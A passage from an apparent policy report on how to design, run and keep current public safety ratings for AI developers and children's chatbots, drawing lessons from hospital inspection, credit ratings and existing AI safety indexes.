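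If a large set of hospital statistics couldn't predict what inspectors would find, a handful of benchmark scores is unlikely to substitute well for inspecting an AI developer. But the statistics may have failed to predict inspectors' ratings because the ratings were unreliable, not because the statistics missed something real. Inspectors in Boyd and colleagues' study also found leadership the hardest question to judge.

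CQC has since commissioned a broader review of the evidence. For *Evidence on what works in regulating health and social care*, Fenney, Baylis and colleagues (2025) identified 521 documents, read 162 of them in full and interviewed ten experts. They organised the review around five problems facing CQC, including inspectors' expertise and the use of risk data, but not whether leadership grades predict later care. They found that information about risk always has gaps, and that relying too much on rules can leave inspectors less aware of risk.

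The review also discusses an approach in which a regulator specifies an outcome and lets each organisation decide how to achieve it. In AI, a scheme could require that someone independent of the sales team can stop a release, without specifying a particular committee. Fenney and colleagues think the approach can be useful if the regulator also supports the organisations, but they found no evidence on how it works in small ones, which include many companies that build chatbots on someone else's model.

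### Mid Staffordshire

Good governance on paper can also hide bad care. Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands suffered severe neglect. Some lay in soiled bedding, and others couldn't reach food or water. Robert Francis, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published the *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* in 2013.

Meanwhile, the trust that ran the hospital was applying to become a foundation trust, a more independent status that the government reserved for organisations it considered well run. The foundation trust regulator approved the application in February 2008. The next month, the Healthcare Commission, which inspected hospitals before CQC, began the investigation that exposed the poor care.

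Hospitals at the time declared for themselves whether they met national standards, and regulators relied heavily on these declarations. The trust's death rate was high, but managers blamed how staff had coded patients' records. Relatives complained and eventually started a public campaign. Francis concluded that the board hadn't listened enough to patients and staff, and that it had put targets, finances and its application ahead of acceptable care.

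A rater who looked only at governance on paper would have badly misjudged the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust. The trust had a board, procedures and a regulator's approval, but the best evidence of danger came from death rates and complaints. The useful evidence about governance was how the board responded to complaints and bad figures, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

### The case for rating products alone

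A critic could use Mid Staffordshire to argue that raters should leave governance out. A chatbot harms a fourteen-year-old through what it tells her, and the company's risk committee does not make her any safer. Product tests measure what the chatbot says. Anyone can repeat them, and a company can improve its result only by changing the product or preparing for the test.

Governance is much harder to observe than product results. Outsiders mainly see documents. A lawyer can write a good policy in a week, whereas making a model recognise self-harm in long conversations may take months. A rating that rewards policies could therefore move money and attention from engineering to paperwork. It would also favour large companies. A careful start-up with six employees may have no committees because all six discuss every release.

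There is also little direct evidence that the arrangements raters look for make AI safer. SaferAI borrowed its criteria from industries such as banking, and many banks had risk officers and board committees before the 2008 financial crisis. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that good AI risk management may require approaches that don't exist yet. If the link between governance and harm is this uncertain, a low governance grade partly reflects the rater's opinion about how companies should organise themselves.

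The critic is right about much of this. If a failure is common enough to show up in a few hundred tests, raters should test for it and pay little attention to what the company has written. A parent choosing a homework helper for this term needs product results most. Documents are also weak evidence, as the critic says. If 95% of well-governed developers and 80% of weakly governed ones have a policy on who can stop a release, finding the policy lowers the chance of weak governance from 50% to 46%, the same drop as one clean year in the earlier example.

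But the argument fails for models that don't exist yet, which nobody can test, and for rare disasters, because no practical number of product tests can rule out a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. The uncertain link between governance and harm is a reason to look for better evidence about governance, since the alternative is to assume that every company will handle its next model equally well.

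The start-up example also suggests that better evidence would be an account of the last time somebody objected to a release and what the team did about it. If all six employees really discuss every release, they should be able to give one.

### Separate grades, caps and entry conditions

A scheme can grade governance separately, limit the overall grade when governance is weak, or refuse to rate a service whose provider doesn't meet a minimum standard of governance.

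A separate governance grade is the simplest option and hides nothing. It suits investors and officials, who have time to read it. But most parents will look only at the overall grade, and a shopping site may leave the governance grade out.

A cap makes weak governance visible in the overall grade. It works best if it depends on facts that two raters would agree about, because a company will fight any judgement that costs it a grade. The Care Quality Commission's *How we aggregate ratings using the rating principles*, a 2022 page on adult social care, lists four failings that each prevent a service from getting better than "requires improvement" for leadership. All of them would translate fairly easily to AI:

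| CQC's condition | A possible version for an AI service |
|---|---|
| The service must have a registered manager but has none, and hasn't taken satisfactory steps to recruit one | No named person can suspend the service |
| The provider breaks another condition of its registration without good reason | The provider breaks a published safety commitment without good reason |
| The provider fails, without good reason, to notify CQC of events that it has to report | The provider fails to report a serious incident to the authorities or the people affected |
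| The provider doesn't return information that CQC has requested | The provider doesn't answer the rater's questions |

A separate rule limits the overall rating to "requires improvement" if the service has breached regulations. CQC lets inspectors consider the effect on people, the service's history and its response when deciding whether an incident counts as a breach. An AI scheme would need similar discretion, or a careful provider could lose its grade over one late incident report.

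xAI would have met the second condition by releasing Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised to share. But a company can avoid meeting the condition by weakening a commitment before it has to act on it. According to FLI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. None of them broke a current commitment by doing so. To address this, a scheme could treat a commitment as binding for a year after the company withdraws it, unless the company publishes a convincing reason for the change.

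An entry condition requires a provider to meet a minimum standard before it can get any rating. For the companion chatbot, the scheme might require a named person who can suspend the service, a complaints channel that reaches a human, and a promise to test each new model version. This prevents a company from advertising good test results while ignoring the basics.

Strict entry conditions can remove the companies that people most need to know about. If FLI required a published safety framework, its index would lose four of its nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai), three of which have an F for governance. A scheme with an entry condition should therefore publicly name every provider that failed it and give the reason. It should also distinguish these providers from those it hasn't examined. The Care Quality Commission uses the label "inspected but not rated" when, for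 example, a service is new or inspectors have too little evidence.

### Tracing one past decision

All three options depend on knowing how a company is governed, so a scheme needs better evidence than the company's written policies. One of the most practical tests is to follow a single release decision from beginning to end. The rater should choose the release, since a company would offer its best example.

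| What the rater asks for | What would be a bad sign |
|---|---|
| Dated results of the safety tests | Important tests finished after the launch |
| The report that the decision-makers read | It left out bad results that the testers had recorded |
| Objections from staff, and the replies | Nobody answered them, or nobody has ever objected to a release |
| The decision, with a name and reasons | Several people attended the meeting, but none of them can say who decided |
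| Problems that the company promised to fix later | The deadlines have passed and the problems remain |

Large developers should already have many of these records. OpenAI's framework requires a report on each model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards, and both go to its Safety Advisory Group. FLI notes that the group went through this process for GPT-5, so an auditor could ask for the two reports and compare their dates with the launch date. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to document important risk decisions and keep the documents for at least ten years.

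A trace can be much more informative than a clean record. Suppose that 80% of well-governed developers and 30% of weakly governed ones would pass a trace. If half of all developers are weakly governed, a pass lowers the chance of weak governance from 50% to 27%, about as much as six clean years. A fail raises it to 78%. These rates are guesses, and a scheme could replace them with measured ones only after tracing decisions at many companies and following what happened to those companies.

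Companies will object that the records contain trade secrets or security details. An independent auditor could read them in private and publish only the answers to a few fixed questions, such as whether the tests finished before the launch. A single trace could also land on a release that a usually well-run company handled poorly, so after a bad result the rater should trace a second release before lowering the grade.

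Raters can test some parts of governance without access to records. For the teenagers' chatbot, a tester posing as a parent could report a dangerous conversation on a Friday evening and measure how long the report takes to reach someone who can act. Raters can also repeat their tests on the day the provider switches to a new model. If the chatbot misses disclosures it used to catch, the provider probably didn't check the new version properly.

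For a rating aimed at parents and schools, I would grade governance separately, cap the rating based on a few checkable failings, and make only the most basic requirements a condition of entry. A provider that refuses to let anyone trace a decision could still be rated "good" for governance if its other evidence is strong, but it shouldn't be rated "outstanding".

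## Running the scheme and keeping ratings current

Tracing a release decision requires access to a company's internal records, which most organisations that rate AI can't get. How much a rater can see depends largely on what kind of organisation it is and who funds it.

### Who can run a rating

| Type of body | Example | Access and powers | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning non-profit | Future of Life Institute | Public documents and voluntary survey answers | Donors |
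| Research group | SaferAI | Published safety frameworks | Grant-makers |
| Consumer body | Common Sense Media | Ordinary user accounts, plus whatever companies agree to disclose | Philanthropists and industry |
| Trade consortium | MLCommons | Models that it can send test prompts to | Member companies |
| Paid auditor | The firms that Illinois will require developers to hire | Internal records and staff, within the terms of the audit | The audited company |
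| Regulator | CQC | Legal power to enter premises, demand records and penalise providers | Registered providers and taxpayers |

A non-profit or a research group can start quickly without anyone's permission, but companies can ignore its questions, as four of the nine did with FLI's latest survey. A trade consortium has engineers who know the systems well, and companies may cooperate with it more readily, but some of its members have a commercial interest in an easy test. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, Bruce Reed, who leads Common Sense Media's AI work, argued that setting standards is much harder than testing against them. He doesn't think the industry can set its own standards, because people don't trust companies to decide what is acceptable for children.

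Only a regulator can insist on seeing records, and a care home that dislikes CQC can't choose another inspectorate. Reed said it would be great if government did this work for AI, but that the current US government was not inclined to. For now, the most practical arrangement may be for an independent body to set the questions and award the grades, using evidence from auditors who have the access it lacks.

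### Conflicts of interest

Common Sense Media launched its Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 with an annual budget of $20 million. Common Sense Media lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the institute's funders but does not say how much each gives. It rates Anthropic's and OpenAI's chatbots.

Reed replies that the organisation has earned its independence over 20 years of rating films and technology, and that funders have no say in the tests, the results or what it publishes. Its ratings offer some support for this. According to Hendrix, it had rated ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for schools "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk". But Hendrix listed those ratings within weeks of the institute's launch, so they show little about how it will treat companies that could later withdraw their money.

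The organisation also has political ties to OpenAI. In January, Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI merged their competing California ballot proposals on children's AI safety and announced that they would jointly support the result. Reed says the institute won't do advocacy, though Common Sense Media will continue to. The separation is limited, since he leads the institute and is also head of AI at its parent organisation. Publishing the size of each company's contribution would let readers judge how much the institute depends on any one of them.

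SaferAI's conflict of interest is that it helped write G42's framework and then scored it. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so a sceptical reader can check G42's scores. But even fair scoring might favour G42, because SaferAI's criteria reflect its own view of good risk management, and a framework it helped write is likely to reflect the same view. G42 scored 38% on governance, second only to Anthropic. SaferAI could ask an outsider to score any framework it has worked on.

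FLI campaigns on AI policy, and companies earn credit in its index for endorsing the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. If reviewers weigh the indicators equally, this one makes up a sixtieth of the overall score, so the difference between an A+ and an F on it is worth about 0.07 points. Another indicator covers companies' engagement with AI safety regulation, and together the two are worth about 0.14 points. That wouldn't raise a failing company's score much, but OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02 points.

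FLI's safeguard is its panel of seven outside experts, who are free to ignore the endorsement. FLI chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but it also selects the indicators and the evidence, and one panellist, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Having a view on regulation doesn't make someone a bad judge of safety tests, but FLI could still report companies' political positions beside the grade instead of counting them towards it.

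### The lesson of credit ratings

Credit rating agencies once earned most of their money from investors, who wanted to know which bonds were safe. Around 1970, the agencies began charging the companies and governments that sell the bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling bonds backed by mortgages could ask several agencies what grades they would probably give, then hire the most generous. An agency that tightened its standards risked losing the business.

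The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top grade in 2006 later lost it. Close agreement among credit raters offers little protection if they all depend on the same customers.

Who chooses the rater matters at least as much as who pays. CQC charges fees to the providers it inspects, but they can't choose a different inspector. An AI scheme that needs companies' money could collect the fees in a common fund and assign the raters itself. The scheme should also announce every assessment at the start, so that a company can't quietly abandon one that is going badly.

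### What the new laws would give a rater

Several recent laws will produce evidence that raters could use, but none of them requires a public grade.

| Law or code | Status | What a rater could use |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and transparency reports |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
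| Illinois SB 315 | Signed on 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same, plus annual audit reports from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026; the state must set its criteria by 1 January 2028 | State-designated verification organisations and summaries of their methods |
| California AB 1405 | Signed on the same day as SB 813 | A state register of AI auditors |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | Frameworks, if companies or the EU's AI Office make them public |

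Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as following one template. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists their main shared duties, including publishing a framework, issuing transparency reports and reporting critical safety incidents. A rater can compare a company's published framework with what it later does. The incident reports may be less useful because companies send them to officials.

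Only Illinois requires an audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other.

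The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that auditors must examine the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has empowered senior staff to carry out its framework. This is close to the governance question outsiders find hardest to answer. But the law doesn't define "internal controls", and the developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets or security. If important findings are redacted, a rater should treat them as unknown.

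A compliance audit also depends on what the company has promised, so a developer with a modest framework could follow it perfectly and get a clean report. The audit duty applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company that builds a companion chatbot on someone else's model would not be covered.

The scheme in California's SB 813 is voluntary. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. They may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an organisation over conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version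 called these organisations "super-auditors" that could judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum.

A company might volunteer for an audit because the law makes it relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if somebody later sues over harm. The main disappointment for raters is that the law doesn't make the auditing organisations publish what they found at any company. Their annual reports cover their own methods, funding and governance. The ban on payment by result also doesn't stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year.

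AB 1405 should make it easier to check who carried out an audit. Its register of auditors sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A rater could give less weight to an audit by a firm that isn't on the register.

### From draft to published grade

A scheme should settle its publication procedure before it has a grade to defend. A reasonable order would be:

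1. Announce the evidence cut-off before work begins.
2. Send the company the draft findings and the evidence, and give it two weeks to reply.
3. Correct factual errors, and keep a record of what changed and why.
4. Publish the grade with a full report and the company's reply.
5. Let somebody who took no part in the grading decide any appeal, and publish the decision.

Companies' corrections will mostly push grades up, as they did in Stanford's transparency index, since companies gain nothing by pointing out that a rater was too generous. The rater therefore needs someone to look for grades that are too high. Readers should also be able to challenge a published grade, because a parent or former employee may know something that the company left out of its reply.

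Companies often edit their web pages, so a rating scheme has to preserve its evidence long enough for others to check it. In *Silent Updates*, a study of how AI providers disclose changes to their models, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) attach a web address, an access date and an exact quotation to each score. Where a page had changed or had too little information, they looked for archived copies from one, three, six and twelve months earlier. When every provider scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

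Companies should be able to appeal on the facts or the procedure, but not just because they dislike the criteria. CQC has traditionally been stricter, reviewing a published rating only if the provider argues that inspectors didn't follow the proper process. The grade should normally stay public during the appeal, marked as disputed. Otherwise a company could hide a bad grade by appealing just before the school year starts.

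Cut-off dates cause arguments when a company fixes a problem after seeing the draft. Suppose the provider of the teenagers' chatbot learns that it will lose marks because nobody can suspend the service, and appoints someone to do so the next day. Raising the grade would reward an untested appointment, but leaving the appointment out of the report would mislead parents. The rater can keep the grade, report the appointment and check three months later whether the person can actually suspend the service. Common Sense Media similarly notes in its product reports any change that a company makes before publication.

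Abraham and Bucknall allow later documents only if they clarify evidence that already applied during the study. This is a sensible rule for grades, but a scheme should still warn readers about serious events after the cut-off. It could put a dated notice beside the grade, such as "This company disclosed a security breach on 30 July, which the grade does not take into account."

The full report should give the reason for each grade in plain language and state what would have earned the next grade up. It should also disclose who paid for the assessment and when the grade expires.

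### Undisclosed changes to products

Even a carefully assigned grade can become wrong after a *silent update*, which is a change to an AI system's behavior that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. The provider might retrain the model, compress it to save money, rewrite its standing instructions, adjust a safety filter, or send some requests to a different model. Users would still see the same app with the same name.

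Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders could detect such changes. They scored nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on 29 questions worth up to 37 points. They also scored seven hosting providers, such as Amazon Bedrock and Together AI, on four questions. They used only public documents and ordinary access to the services.

| What the provider offers | Number of providers |
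|---|---|
| Version numbers or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Safety test results with figures | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one exact version | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which version each general model name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Notices of safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| The exact version used in its safety tests | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to match the model in service to its safety tests | 0 of 9 |

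The average score was 16.4 points. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, though Meta restricted access to its service during part of the study. Cohere scored 22, but two questions about consumer chatbots didn't apply to it, so it earned a slightly larger share of its available points than OpenAI did.

Anthropic was the only provider that named the version it had tested, and it met the criterion only partly. Some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest results across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. OpenAI published detailed safety results for GPT-5 but did not specify which dated version had produced them.

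General model names are particularly unreliable for identifying versions. Software developers could request "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months, during which DeepSeek's release notes recorded ten successive versions under that name. Raters know even less about the versions behind consumer chatbots, since none of the seven companies that run one disclosed the exact version it was using.

The host matters too, because the same model can behave differently from one host to another. Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria, but Microsoft's Azure switches on content filters that OpenAI's own service doesn't use. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon listed it for another 143 days.

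Better disclosure is technically possible. The hosting service Replicate labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so any change produces a different code. A tester can record the code and later confirm that nothing has changed. A company could publish such codes while keeping its models secret, although someone with inside access would have to confirm that the codes were genuine.

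The study measures disclosure, so it doesn't establish how often providers change their models secretly or whether those changes make the models less safe. One person did all the scoring. The co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers independently.

Retesting may also break a contract. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers' terms ban benchmarking or contain broader restrictions on competitors that could cover it. Cohere's terms ban it explicitly. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and benchmarking was reportedly among its concerns. A non-profit rater isn't a competitor, but it should read the terms before it publishes. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for testing done in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

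### CQC's ageing ratings

The Care Quality Commission couldn't keep its ratings current, even though health and care services change more slowly than chatbots. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* (2024) examined ten years of records, up to 30 July 2024. Services rated "requires improvement" had waited an average of 360 days for another inspection, 21% longer than at the end of 2019. Those rated "inadequate" had waited an average of 136 days, or 264 for general NHS hospitals.

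These averages probably understate the delay because they exclude services still waiting to be reinspected. The analysis found no reinspection for about 3,537 services rated "requires improvement" and 268 rated "inadequate", but it couldn't include visits under CQC's new framework.

The average age of CQC's overall ratings almost doubled, from two years in 2020 to three years and eleven months in 2024. "Inadequate" ratings were a year old on average, and "outstanding" ones were almost five years old. CQC was right to reinspect bad services first, but this meant that patients who chose the best-rated services were relying on the oldest evidence.

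A recent date on a rating can also mislead. Wythenshawe Hospital in Manchester had an overall rating from 2023, but three of the five grades it was based on dated from 2019. The department couldn't work out how common this was. An AI scheme can avoid the problem by printing a date beside every grade and dating the overall rating by its oldest grade.

### When to rate again

AI ratings need triggers, which are events that start a new assessment ahead of schedule. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds for providers. A large change in a model's abilities or refusals would require new safety tests, a measurable drift in its behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter would require a public notice. They propose these to replace vague legal terms such as "material change", and say their numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

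A rating scheme could adapt the idea as follows:

| Trigger | What the rater does |
|---|---|
| The provider switches to a new model | Repeats all product tests and asks for the provider's own results |
| The service gains a tool, a memory or wider permissions | Tests for harms that the new feature makes possible |
| A serious incident occurs | Reviews the grades for harm, response to problems and governance |
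| The provider weakens a safety policy | Reviews the governance grade |
| A routine check finds different behaviour | Asks the provider what changed, then repeats the affected tests |

The scheme should mark the grade "under review" as soon as a trigger occurs. Providers should have to report the first four events as a condition of being rated, and they should lose the grade if they conceal one.

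The routine check is meant to catch changes that nobody reports. Suppose the teenagers' chatbot missed 3% of disclosures of self-harm when raters first tested it. Each month the rater sends it 200 private test messages and investigates if it misses 12 or more. If nothing has changed, the check has about a 2% chance of raising a false alarm. If the miss rate has risen to 10%, the check has about a 98% chance of catching it. Over twelve months the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%, so after an alarm the rater should run more tests before deciding whether to lower the grade.

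Some changes will not trigger a reassessment, so each grade also needs an expiry date. Six months seems reasonable for a product and twelve for a company's governance, which usually changes more slowly. When a grade expires, the scheme should archive it and list the service as "not currently rated". Otherwise a company could keep advertising a "good" grade it earned with a model it no longer uses.

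Expiry dates limit how many services a scheme can cover. A team that can complete 60 full assessments a year could rate 60 chatbots once each. But if each chatbot needs two scheduled assessments a year and, on average, one more after a trigger, the team can keep only 20 ratings current. It should choose the 20 chatbots used by the most children and tell parents that it hasn't rated the others.

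## Whether ratings change behaviour and how they are gamed

Keeping grades up to date is expensive and worthwhile only if they change how somebody behaves. A rating could make the teenagers' chatbot safer in at least five ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Route | What would happen | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers choose differently | Schools switch to a better-rated chatbot | Contracts move away from badly rated services soon after publication |
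| Reputation suffers | Bad headlines embarrass the provider into fixing a fault | The provider fixes what the headlines criticised and leaves other faults alone |
| Staff gain an argument | The head of safety uses a low grade to win a bigger budget | Dated emails or minutes that mention the grade |
| Regulators act | An official opens an investigation | Case files or new rules that cite the rating |
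| The provider learns what good practice is | It reads the criteria and appoints someone who can suspend the service | Changes made before the first grade, including at companies that nobody has rated |

The last route works before anyone has awarded a grade. Fenney and colleagues report that most compliance with regulators comes from organisations that understand what the regulator wants and act in advance. This only works if the standards are clear, and CQC had largely wasted the opportunity because care providers couldn't tell what it expected. An AI rater should therefore publish its grade descriptors well before the first assessment. Early publication makes the rating's effect harder to measure, though, because comparing the first and second grades will miss everything that companies fixed before the first assessment.

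### Evidence from restaurants and hospitals

The best-known evidence that public grades work comes from Los Angeles County, which introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. Scores could have risen only because inspectors became more lenient, so the paper also compared the county's hospital admissions for foodborne illness with those in the rest of California, and found that the county's admissions fell by 20%.

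That last result has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with better data and found the same apparent effect in other southern California counties, none of which had changed how they graded restaurants. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit the south before Los Angeles introduced grading, so illness there was likely to fall afterwards anyway.

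AI ratings could also easily appear to cause improvements that would have happened without them. People tend to set up ratings after a scandal, when companies are already under pressure to improve and a better year is likely to follow an unusually bad one.

Evidence that CQC's work improves care is also weak. Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson (2019) studied pressure ulcers and falls that harmed patients in English hospitals, and found no clear benefit from inspection. Their study covers only these two measures of care, and it can't separate the effect of the published rating from that of the visit. But CQC can prosecute providers and restrict what they do, and if its effect is still this hard to detect, a charity that can only publish letter grades will probably struggle to demonstrate one.

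Ratings can also make behaviour worse. Fenney and colleagues warn that ratings compiled from indicators can create perverse incentives, and that fear of the regulator can lead organisations to focus on looking good instead of doing good. In the 2000s, for example, English emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival, and some hospitals left them waiting outside in ambulances until staff were confident of meeting the target.

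The review also found that regulators who penalise organisations for being honest about their risks may get less honesty in future. This is a serious problem for AI raters, who depend on companies to disclose most incidents.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has graded developers four times. It added companies over time, so the last column averages only the seven that appear in each of the three most recent editions.

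| Edition | Companies | Highest grade | Answered the survey | Average score of the same seven companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | C | Few | – |
| July 2025 | 7 | C+ (2.64) | 3 | 1.40 |
| December 2025 | 8 | C+ (2.67) | 5 | 1.64 |
| July 2026 | 9 | C+ (2.66) | 5 | 1.47 |

Anthropic came first every time, and its score has barely moved since July 2025. The average for the seven companies rose by 0.24 points and then lost most of the gain.

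Two Chinese developers, Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) and DeepSeek, account for about two thirds of the rise. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower their scores. The December edition came with a section on Chinese regulation, so some of the improvement may reflect fairer grading. Changes to the indicators also make the trend harder to interpret.

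Survey participation is the clearest sign that companies care about the index. In FLI's announcement of the December results, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called it a win for transparency that five companies had taken part "for the first time". But three of the five had already answered the July survey, so only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new. Meta joined in 2026, but xAI dropped out, and the share of companies answering fell from 63% to 56%.

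FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He may well be right, but he has an interest in saying so, and the article includes no example of a decision that the survey changed. A company's policy staff can also fill in a survey without anyone else at the company changing what they do.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta retreated from their pledges to pause development, a setback that was the most important change during this period. FLI's reviewers objected strongly, but the companies' grades for safety frameworks hardly reflect it.

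| Company | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, between the two editions, and its grade for safety frameworks went up. The Future of Life Institute says reviewers found the company's framework the most detailed of the nine, with defined risk tiers, an officer responsible for the policy and outside reviews. These features deserve credit, but a company that can offset a broken promise by adding detail elsewhere has little reason to keep an expensive one. A cap on the grades of companies that withdraw commitments would have prevented this.

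The reviewers attribute the retreat to competition, since the companies now make strict safeguards depend on whether their rivals adopt them too. A developer that paused alone could lose customers and researchers within months, which would hurt it much more than a slightly lower grade.

### What the ratings may have caused

FLI gives each company recommendations, so researchers can check whether the company followed them. A company that did may have had other reasons for doing so.

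| Recommendation | Position by July 2026 | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI should publish full whistleblowing policies (July 2025) | Only Anthropic has | OpenAI's example; California's new whistleblower protections |
| Z.ai should publish the safety framework it promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul (July 2025) | It hasn't | – |
| DeepSeek should publish a safety framework (July 2025) | It hasn't | – |
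| Meta should answer FLI's survey (December 2025) | It has | A change of leadership |
| Anthropic and OpenAI should make their danger thresholds measurable (December 2025) | FLI has had to repeat the recommendation | – |

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the best candidate for a case where a rating changed a developer's behaviour. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for the policy in July 2025. By December, according to FLI, Anthropic had shared more details and promised to release a public version soon, and it published the policy before the next edition's cut-off. The timing and the close match with the request are consistent with FLI's influence, but California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI developers, came into force in the same months and could also explain the change.

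OpenAI published its policy before any of the others, but probably not because of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) ratings. FLI notes that OpenAI published it only after journalists had revealed the company's highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. If a rater had graded OpenAI shortly before the publication, people might have credited the rating for it.

Praise doesn't guarantee that a good practice will continue. In July 2025, reviewers commended Anthropic as the only company to have run a human uplift trial, which tests whether an AI model makes people better at a dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack. A year later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) found no such trial at any company for the flagship models it assessed.

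It is even harder to tell whether ratings change behaviour by influencing regulators. Illinois now requires independent audits, which FLI had called for, but FLI also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. If a legislator adopts one of FLI's ideas, the campaign may have had more influence than the index.

A rater could measure its influence with a simple experiment. Suppose FLI drew up 80 recommendations that weren't urgent, published a random half and withheld the rest for one edition. If companies adopted 12 of the 40 published recommendations and nine of the 40 unpublished ones, they would probably have adopted most of the 12 anyway, and the difference of three could easily be chance. The experiment would delay some useful advice by several months.

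A rating may cause changes that are not improvements. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises it for releasing models openly, which lets customers add the safeguards they need and lets outsiders examine the models. If Mistral is right, a developer could raise its grade by keeping its models closed, even where openness would be safer.

### Rise and fall of the transparency scores

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest record among the AI ratings. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The fall weakens the evidence from the first two years that the index had made the industry much more open.

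Part of the rise came from a change in method. In 2023 the Stanford team searched for the information itself, while in 2024 it asked developers to submit reports. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. The 2025 edition used different indicators and a different group of companies, so the fall is also hard to interpret. Individual companies can still make large gains. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, went from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

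In the 2025 results, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the industry group Frontier Model Forum, finished together in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a low score to protect their reputations but see little to gain from a high one. If so, a rating can get large companies to improve to the average, but a rater who wants more will need to raise the minimum standard from time to time.

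The explanation is plausible but hard to test with only five companies. The same five, plus Microsoft, ranked in the top six when Wang and colleagues scored companies on their promises to the White House. The Forum's members may instead be good at some kinds of disclosure and average at others.

### How companies can game a rating

A company games a rating when it raises its grade without making its service safer, which it can do without lying. The main forms of gaming need different countermeasures, all of which have drawbacks.

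| Form of gaming | How it shows | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a model to known tests | The model does much better on published prompts than on new ones | Undisclosed tests | Outsiders can't check the prompts, and the rater has to keep writing more |
| Writing policies to match the criteria | The wording follows the rubric, but nobody has used the policy | Spot checks; rotating indicators | The rater needs access to records, and trends become harder to follow |
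| Improving self-reported data | The company's figures improve while independent records don't | Cross-checking against incidents | The rater needs records that the company doesn't control |
| Choosing which product to submit | The tested version differs from the one customers get | Testing through ordinary accounts | The rater pays for access and may breach the terms of service |
| Withholding information | Answers are missing where they would do most damage | Counting silence against the company | Careful companies with good reasons for secrecy lose marks |

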